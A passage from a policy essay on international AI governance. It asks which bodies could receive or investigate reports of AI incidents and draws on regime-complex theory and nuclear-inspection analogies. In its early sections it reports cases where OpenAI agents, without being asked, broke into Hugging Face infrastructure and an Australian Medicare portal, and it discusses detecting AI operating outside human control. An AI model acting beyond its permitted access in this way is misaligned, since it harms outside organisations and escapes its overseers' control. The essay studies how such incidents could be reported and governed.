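Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market. The July attack involved both a commercial product, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If an attack involved only a prototype, the company would have a stronger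 argument that it owed the AI Office no report, even if the damage was the same.

The EU therefore has the closest thing to an international incident authority. But its 27 member states gave it these powers through treaties that go much further than most governments would accept at the UN, and it has no duty to protect an Australian health portal.

### The worldwide bodies

No UN agency has a mandate to receive reports of accidents at AI companies or to investigate them. The UN does have a permanent forum where states discuss cyber security, but it has no investigators, and OpenAI had no duty to report to it. States can use a UN directory of contact points to reach the right official in another government quickly. They have also agreed on voluntary norms, including one against knowingly letting others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. That norm hardly fits an accident that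 the company itself had not noticed.

Interpol helps national police forces exchange information, but it cannot open its own criminal investigations or order a company to stop a test. The United States and Australia have both joined the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which lets police request electronic evidence from each other. In the Medicare case, however, the Australian police had no investigation to request evidence for. Access to a computer must also be intentional to fall under the convention, and prosecutors would have trouble proving that when a company's agent did something nobody had asked it to do.

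The international network of AI safety institutes has more technical skill but no power to demand a developer's records. Australia's institute, which would have been a natural choice to inform the other members, heard nothing until nine days after OpenAI's email.

Public records of both incidents mostly show contact between companies and national authorities. The Australian documents describe messages among OpenAI, Australian agencies and ministers' offices in the first nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI's July account mentions Hugging Face, outside advisers and the owners of other affected services. Police or diplomats may have made contact privately, so an international body could have helped without appearing in these records.

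The OECD recorded the July attack in its incident monitor. The entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI accepted responsibility. Its summary is AI-generated, and the entry carries a notice that it should not be reported as the OECD's official view. The monitor could not have picked up the Medicare incident in the three months before it became public.

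### Would an international body have done better?

Both incidents look like "deviations", the mildest degree of loss of control defined by Stix and colleagues. Deviations fall below the economic threshold that US officials use to identify disasters of national importance. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its systems and replace credentials, but found no tampering with its public models. Marles called the effect of the Medicare incident "relatively minor". National authorities are probably the right bodies to respond to events of this size.

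The delays also had fairly ordinary causes. OpenAI did not monitor its agents closely enough, then waited to tell Australia, and Services Australia was slow to pass on the warning. If a law had required OpenAI to report within two days of recording the incident, Australia would have known by 14 August, almost four weeks sooner. Either an international body or an Australian regulator could have received that report.

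Outsiders would find detection harder to improve. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts on whether investigators could use open sources to notice AI systems operating outside human control. They were fairly optimistic about signs such as conversations that users share online, and proposed an international monitoring body independent of AI developers. But they rated the chance of spotting unexpected connections to outside computers, the sort of sign that mattered in both incidents, as low unless a regulator had access to private data. The paper, dated 23 June, four days after the agent entered the Medicare portal, noted that nobody had yet confirmed a real loss-of-control incident on which to test such methods.

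The case for an international body would be stronger if its job were to connect incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about cyber incidents involving its agents. Each organisation learned about its own case, and only OpenAI could see them all. A shared register would let governments check whether the same model had caused problems elsewhere and whether a company's fixes had worked. It would also help them notice a series of small failures that might precede a large one.

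Two incidents are not enough to judge how often such failures occur, especially since both involved the same American company. OpenAI found the Medicare access because it reviewed its own record. A developer that reviewed less would have less to report and might seem safer. Neither incident tested how governments would cooperate if a system were still running, killing people or spreading across many countries at once.

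### Reporting between states

On 10 November Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review sets no rule or starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), though the Express Tribune's headline, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), makes the reporting duty sound settled. The government also plans a regulator that could test models and penalise companies, and officials will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by AI. Legislation is not due before 2027. OpenAI has told Australian parliamentarians that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

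A national law of this kind would require a foreign company to inform Australia, but would not oblige the company's home government to do anything. Under a 1986 convention adopted after Chernobyl, a state where a nuclear accident threatens to spread radioactive material across borders must notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. No similar treaty covers AI, so the United States had no such duty towards Australia, even if it had known about the Medicare access.

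The closest new arrangement is between the United States and China. In late September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the talks an AI dialogue. The two sides planned another exchange by November. Altman had briefed the Security Council that same week in September, but the briefing did not give the Council an incident to investigate or a procedure for reporting one.

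The channel came too late for the summer's incidents and would not have suited them, since neither involved China. It could matter more if an American company's AI agent damaged a Chinese power grid during a test. Chinese officials might take the damage for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could keep them from retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, each promising to warn the other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

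However, a government can only explain an accident it knows about. In July OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and no federal law required it to tell the government. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, American officials might have denied involvement in good faith and then had to retract the denial a week later. The channel will therefore depend on how closely developers monitor their agents and how quickly they must report to their governments. Australia and every other third country would still have to wait for a company, or one of the two governments, to tell them.

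## Theory and historical comparison: does the division of responsibility cause the gap?

When a company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a foreign computer, other countries have to wait for the company or a government to warn them, because no international body is responsible for doing so. The cause may be how states have divided responsibility for AI. But the most powerful states may not want any international body to have this role, in which case a better division would change little. Political scientists have debated the same question in trade, climate and nuclear policy, and their theories and historical cases help distinguish the two explanations.

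### How a regime complex can leave gaps

A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 to describe the rules on plant genetic resources, where farming, trade, patent and environmental bodies all had a say. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses a stricter definition, which requires at least three regimes on a common issue, with overlapping members and potentially problematic interactions. A regime here means the principles, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow. AI governance easily meets the stricter definition.

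Mandates can overlap and still leave gaps, most simply when a risk falls between them. If a general-purpose model helps a novice make a pathogen, the WHO can deal with the outbreak and the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention can deal with the weapon, but neither is responsible for the model. Both could do their jobs properly and the developer could still sell the model without testing it.

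Governments can also choose the forum that suits them, which scholars call forum shopping. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI. Cihon and colleagues report that the United States vetoed it in the G7 the next year and that negotiations moved to the OECD. The result was the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller group that the United States helped found in 2020. When the UN appointed the members of its own scientific panel in 2026, the United States voted against them.

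A third possibility is that every forum leaves to others the tasks that would burden powerful states most, such as inspections and limits on what their companies may build. Each forum may instead take on principles, studies and training courses, which burden those states little.

The rival explanation is that the arrangement of institutions hardly matters, because the United States and China do not want binding limits on such a valuable technology and any forum that tried to impose them would fail. Cihon and colleagues take this possibility seriously, noting that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had explicit American support and may simply have given American power an institutional form.

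### Mandates or unwilling states?

Narrow mandates do not appear to be the main obstacle, because bodies with wide ones have not acted either. The UN General Assembly can discuss almost any subject and the Security Council can impose duties on every state, yet neither has adopted binding rules for frontier models. States also had the chance to set a new mandate in 2025, when they designed the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, and they narrowed it from one draft to the next.

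However, a forum would not necessarily fail. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets foreign inspectors visit their chemical plants. This example somewhat overstates states' willingness to accept inspection, because these three had little use for chemical weapons. A more relevant example is the EU, whose AI Office can require American developers to answer its questions without the US government's consent, because those companies want to sell their models in Europe.

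Different tasks may also be missing for different reasons. The reluctance of powerful states better explains the lack of international inspections and limits on training. It less convincingly explains the lack of a shared register of incidents or a duty to warn third countries, which would burden those states much less. The United States and China have already agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, so they might tolerate a wider one if some body were responsible for running it. American hostility to new UN institutions makes even this uncertain.

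### Rivalry and weak institutions

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) combines the two explanations. It distinguishes "first-order" cooperation problems, which come from rivalry among states, from "second-order" problems, which come from the poor condition of the institutions meant to overcome that rivalry.

Rivalry is a problem in every field because no world government can enforce agreements, so each state has to guess whether the others will comply. The guess is riskier with AI because one breakthrough can strengthen both an economy and an army. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China's progress, while China has used industrial policy to strengthen its companies. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, a Chinese delegate said the American controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. Either government's measures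 can give the other a reason for distrust, even if it describes them as precautions.

International institutions could reduce this distrust by giving governments a place to talk and a way to check whether promises are kept. But many were created when there were fewer independent states and problems were simpler. Decolonisation brought in more governments, while voting rules and habits changed slowly. States then created new bodies to get around the old ones, which left even more mandates to coordinate.

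Roberts and colleagues call AI governance a "weak regime complex", in which bodies have some links but mostly work separately. They consider some of this separation harmless, since diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have little reason to coordinate with engineers who write risk-management standards for businesses. It does more damage when bodies write competing principles so vague that governments can endorse the same words and do opposite things. For example, all G20 members endorsed fairness in AI, but the EU moved to ban facial recognition on those grounds (its final law bans only some uses), while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity.

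Non-binding texts can gain practical support over time. Roberts and colleagues report that in March 2023, fewer than a quarter of the countries that had adopted UNESCO's Recommendation were working with UNESCO on its tools. By 2025, more than a third had at least begun UNESCO's readiness assessment.

Roberts and colleagues favor strengthening the existing bodies and the links between them over building an ambitious new agency. They also observe that China, the EU and the United States might be able to reduce the main risks by themselves, since so few places can develop or regulate advanced AI. An agreement would then be simpler than in health, where many more governments matter, but the three disagree about what rules are needed.

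Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also argued for several linked institutions in 2024. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that they considered it inappropriate to copy any single existing institution and expected a regime complex to emerge. The advantage of this approach is that each task can go to a suitable body. Scientists could assess risks in one place while a smaller group of governments negotiated inspections in another, and a failure in one would not stop the other. The weakness is that if a task were left uncovered, none of these bodies could make another take it on.

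### Would a central body do better?

Before the release of ChatGPT, Cihon and colleagues asked what the history of other institutions suggests about putting a subject under one global body. They did not defend any particular design. Trade is fairly close to having a single body because the WTO covers most of it, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

One argument for centralisation is that it can give an international body more political power. Governments have kept trade measures out of environmental treaties for fear of breaking WTO rules, so the WTO influences subjects it does not govern. No environmental body has comparable authority. Dividing responsibility can also create conflicts between goals. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, gases that spare the ozone but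 strongly warm the climate. The parties did not agree to phase down these gases until 2016. AI governance already has a similar conflict, because some trade agreements restrict governments from demanding source code that a safety regulator might need to see.

A central body would also be cheaper to take part in. Each environmental agreement has its own meetings and reports, and a small foreign ministry cannot keep up with them all. Campaign groups and poorer governments have the same trouble keeping up with the organisations that work on AI. Those organisations also waste money, because each has to hire its own machine-learning experts.

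The main drawback is that large institutions take a long time to create. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on 38 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the later round also produced the WTO and the TRIPS agreement. But Cihon and colleagues cite legal research that found slow progress on new technologies when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know more than governments, and both conditions apply to AI.

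A central body can also be vulnerable to lobbying and hard to reform. Lobbyists need to influence only one institution, and critics accused the WHO of yielding to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. The worst outcome might be a body that became useless without collapsing, since governments could cite it as a reason not to try anything else. Expiry dates and regular renegotiation would reduce this danger.

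Centralisation also makes it harder to combine wide membership with strict rules. Negotiators put few legal obligations in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The other parties accepted these weaker terms, but the United States has since left twice. Cihon and colleagues see some promise in dividing a subject into several smaller agreements, which would let a powerful state join at least a few.

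The effect of forum shopping depends on who does it. Developing countries wanted to discuss intellectual property in the UN's trade and development conference, but rich countries moved the subject to WIPO and then to the trade talks that created the WTO, where they got their way. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel mines used the same tactic against the military powers, and most campaigners welcomed the result. The United States has led most of the successful cases, so the freedom to change forums tends to favour states that are already strong.

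Either a single body or several separate ones could also achieve coordination. A single body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves, as when many trade treaties converged in the WTO. Some scholars prefer a "polycentric" system, with many decision-makers, because governments can try different policies and learn from the results. But the trade system took decades to converge, which may be too slow for frontier models that change within months.

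Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body with a manageable set of issues could be an improvement, while a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They sensibly recommend watching the existing institutions for conflicts, cooperation and signs that they are filling gaps on their own. Their historical cases illustrate the considerations but cannot show how much weight each deserves. Environmental governance, their main example of harmful fragmentation, also includes the Montreal Protocol, one of the most successful treaties on any subject.

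Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh are more confident that centralisation is needed. Their 2025 report for the World Internet Conference calls for a framework centred on the UN because, they argue, national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders. But they also blame countries that seek an advantage through export controls and technology blockades. That complaint, which matches the Chinese government's position, is about rivalry between countries, which a central body would not remove.

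### Eight tasks and four possible institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts with tasks rather than the number of bodies. It lists eight tasks that might need international action and groups them into four possible institutions. Several of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and another was Yoshua Bengio.

A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts agree on the opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for global warming. Ho and colleagues warned that politics might interfere and that there was too little research to summarise, whereas the IPCC's latest assessment at the time drew on 234 scientists and 14,000 papers. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would do new research with large computers and access to companies' models. But companies might refuse access, and the project could draw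 safety researchers away from the laboratories that build the most capable models.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced models for countries that lack them, much as the alliance Gavi helps poorer countries obtain vaccines. It could offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules, but it might also spread dangerous capabilities. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do. States could encourage participation by refusing to import AI from countries it has not certified, as they can bar airlines from countries that neglect international aviation standards.

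| Task | Who does it internationally in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research on AI safety | Partly the network of safety institutes, which compares testing methods but has no joint laboratory |
| Agreement on opportunities and risks | The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel |
| Development of frontier models | No international body |
| Access to AI | Partly UN agencies and other training programmes, but the proposed global fund did not exist by July |
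| Safety norms and standards | Partly the G7, the OECD, ISO and IEC, without common thresholds for severe risk |
| Help with applying standards | Partly UNESCO, mostly on ethics |
| Checks on compliance | No worldwide body, only the EU's AI Office for the EU market |
| Control of inputs such as chips | No international body, only individual governments through export controls |

In 2023 Ho and colleagues found existing international efforts for only three of the eight tasks: agreeing on risks, setting standards, and controlling inputs. Governments have since made the most progress on scientific assessment, where the UN's panel closely resembles the proposed Commission.

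In the scheme of Ho and colleagues, only checking compliance and controlling inputs would clearly help manage rivalry between states. These tasks are also among the most intrusive, and no worldwide body does either. This could be because every forum declines the burdensome tasks, but the reluctance of powerful states would explain it just as well, since those states would bear most of the burden.

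### What makes nuclear inspection possible

In 2023 António Guterres and Sam Altman pointed to the IAEA as a possible model for overseeing AI. Its inspections work because the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon is hard to produce and can be measured. A state under full inspection declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and check whether the accounts balance. They mainly look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

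The inspections also depend on consent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspection of all their nuclear material in return for access to peaceful technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. The system has had serious failures. Before 1991, inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme because they mainly visited sites Iraq had declared. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

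Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found wide interest in controlling chips, because they are physical objects and their supply chain is concentrated. Mauricio Baker, whose work she reviewed, argued in 2023 that AI might eventually be no harder to verify than nuclear arms, provided inspectors focused on hardware and governments prepared the technical methods early enough.

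The nuclear comparison has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than nuclear material, and most have ordinary uses. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre without learning whether they were training a weather model or a frontier model. Anyone with access to a trained model's weights can also copy them, which has no nuclear equivalent.

Any threshold would also go out of date. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, but Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that cost a billion dollars to train today would cost about a million in six years. A rule aimed only at the largest projects would then miss a model as dangerous as today's billion-dollar one.

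The most serious difference is who would have to admit inspectors. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty open only the civilian sites they choose, while its other members accept full inspection. For AI, inspectors would mainly need access to the United States and China. An exact copy of the nuclear system could therefore cover nearly every country except the two that matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention would be a better model in this respect, because it applies the same rules to all its members.

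Many of the scholars Hatz reviewed point out that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to unite governments, but Hiroshima did not unite them for long. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The IAEA opened only in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. China would probably object to an AI treaty that froze the American lead, as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

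Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ, because they supply concepts, warn against past mistakes and make bold proposals easier to discuss. They are much less useful for prediction, because there has been only one nuclear age and its lesson depends on the year chosen. Events in 1946 suggest that rivals will refuse international control, while the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 suggests that they will bargain once both have something to fear. History can disprove the claim that great powers never accept limits, but it cannot show how likely they are to accept limits on AI.

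### The line between civilian and military AI

The IAEA comparison is especially useful for understanding the division between civilian and military mandates. One of the agency's main tasks is to watch for nuclear material being diverted from peaceful to military use, and no international body does the same for AI. The UN's panel and dialogue, China's new AI organisation and the Council of Europe's convention all exclude military AI or national defence.

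Suppose a company sells a copy of its frontier model to a defence ministry, which removes the safeguards for its own research. The company's original remains a civilian matter, but the ministry's copy is outside the civilian bodies' mandates, and outside the CCW unless someone connects it to a weapon. If the ministry lost control of its copy, it could damage the same hospitals and power grids as the original could.

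States created most of this gap deliberately, to keep outsiders away from their armed forces. But they already accept some limits on military secrecy. Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, but it must tell the agency how much. A similar rule for AI could require governments to report that their armed forces had acquired a highly capable model, without revealing what they did with it.

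Another option is to ignore the distinction. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, whether nuclear or conventional, which made cheating easier to detect. Both countries could manage without those missiles, but few governments would give up general-purpose models on the same terms. So for AI it would be more practical to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart, as one of the studies in Hatz's review recommends.

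### Does international law already require states to act?

A missing mandate would matter less if every state already had a duty to deal with the risk. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law obliges states to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is.

Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle that also covers AI. In its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The evidence for such a principle is much stronger for the environment than for other subjects. Treaties on chemicals and food safety contain versions of it, but a World Trade Organization panel observed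 in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general law. The International Court of Justice used it in 2025 as a guide to states' duties on climate change, but that is also an environmental subject.

The precautionary principle must also require action, not merely permit it. In 2011 a chamber of the UN's law of the sea tribunal held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Other lawyers think the principle merely allows governments to restrict products not yet proven harmful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact meaning is unsettled. Even the weaker reading could help a government defend a ban on a dangerous model in a trade dispute.

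The right to life is supposed to turn precaution into a firm duty. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those that private companies create. According to the UN committee that monitors the covenant, a state can fail in this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has reached similar conclusions about dangerous industries. It held Turkey responsible after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in 1993 and killed 39 people. But experts had warned the authorities about that tip, and methane is well understood. By contrast, Druzin and colleagues say scientists dispute whether the risk of extinction by AI exists at all.

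One of their own examples shows how difficult such a case would be. In *Billy v. Australia*, the UN committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait islanders in 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islands. A government accused of neglecting the risks of future AI systems could also argue that there is still time to act.

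Another objection, from the legal scholar John McGinnis, is that regulation would sacrifice certain benefits to guard against a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, who nonetheless accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. Their reply is a reasonable policy argument for regulation, but it does not establish a legal duty to regulate.

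Enforcement would be difficult even if courts accepted the duty. The European Court can hear complaints against Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but not against the United States or China. China has never ratified the covenant, and the United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN committee.

The argument is most convincing for modest duties, such as assessing the risk, supervising dangerous activities and sharing information. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal told Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant, because "prudence and caution" required it. The same reasoning could support a duty to warn another country about a runaway AI agent. It is much harder to argue for a duty to stop companies from training frontier models, especially since courts usually let states choose how to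 protect life. But if the modest duties apply, a government cannot excuse neglecting them by pointing out that no international body has a mandate.

### The case for keeping catastrophic risk out of UN agencies

Someone can take catastrophic risk seriously and still not want UN agencies to handle it. To find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, evaluators need expertise in biology and machine learning, powerful computers and the developer's cooperation. A few national institutes and companies have most of these, but WIPO and UNESCO do not, and they would have to compete with AI companies for staff. The results could also be dangerous, because a detailed report on what the model got right might help someone make one. An agency that answers to nearly 200 governments is poorly suited to keeping such a report secret.

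Small groups can also act faster. Ho and colleagues see value in a broad international organisation but think smaller groups of states may have to deal with urgent risks first.

Deadlock, which is common in the CCW, would do more harm than delay would. While a UN negotiation was stalled, opponents could reject every other proposal on the grounds that the UN was already dealing with the matter.

Finally, UN agencies have other work that their poorer members value more. Without extra money, a specialist in frontier models might replace someone who helps a health ministry. Donors can also change an agency's priorities by paying for work on the problem that worries them most. Polio eradication, which donors funded separately, made up about a fifth of the WHO's budget for 2018 and 2019. The polio programme also helped poor countries detect other diseases, but tests of American and Chinese models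 would bring those countries fewer side benefits.

Together, these arguments make a strong case against asking an existing UN agency to test or inspect frontier models, but a weaker case for leaving everything to small groups. The AI summits did not need the UN's consent, yet their hosts still let references to severe harm disappear from the declarations. A small group also has little reason to warn countries outside it.

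The IAEA's emergency centre has staff on call day and night to receive reports of nuclear accidents and alert other governments. A similar office for AI incidents could pass on warnings without a laboratory, dangerous test results or agreement on how likely extinction is. It could start with a list of contacts and a few staff, and would take very little from anyone's development budget.
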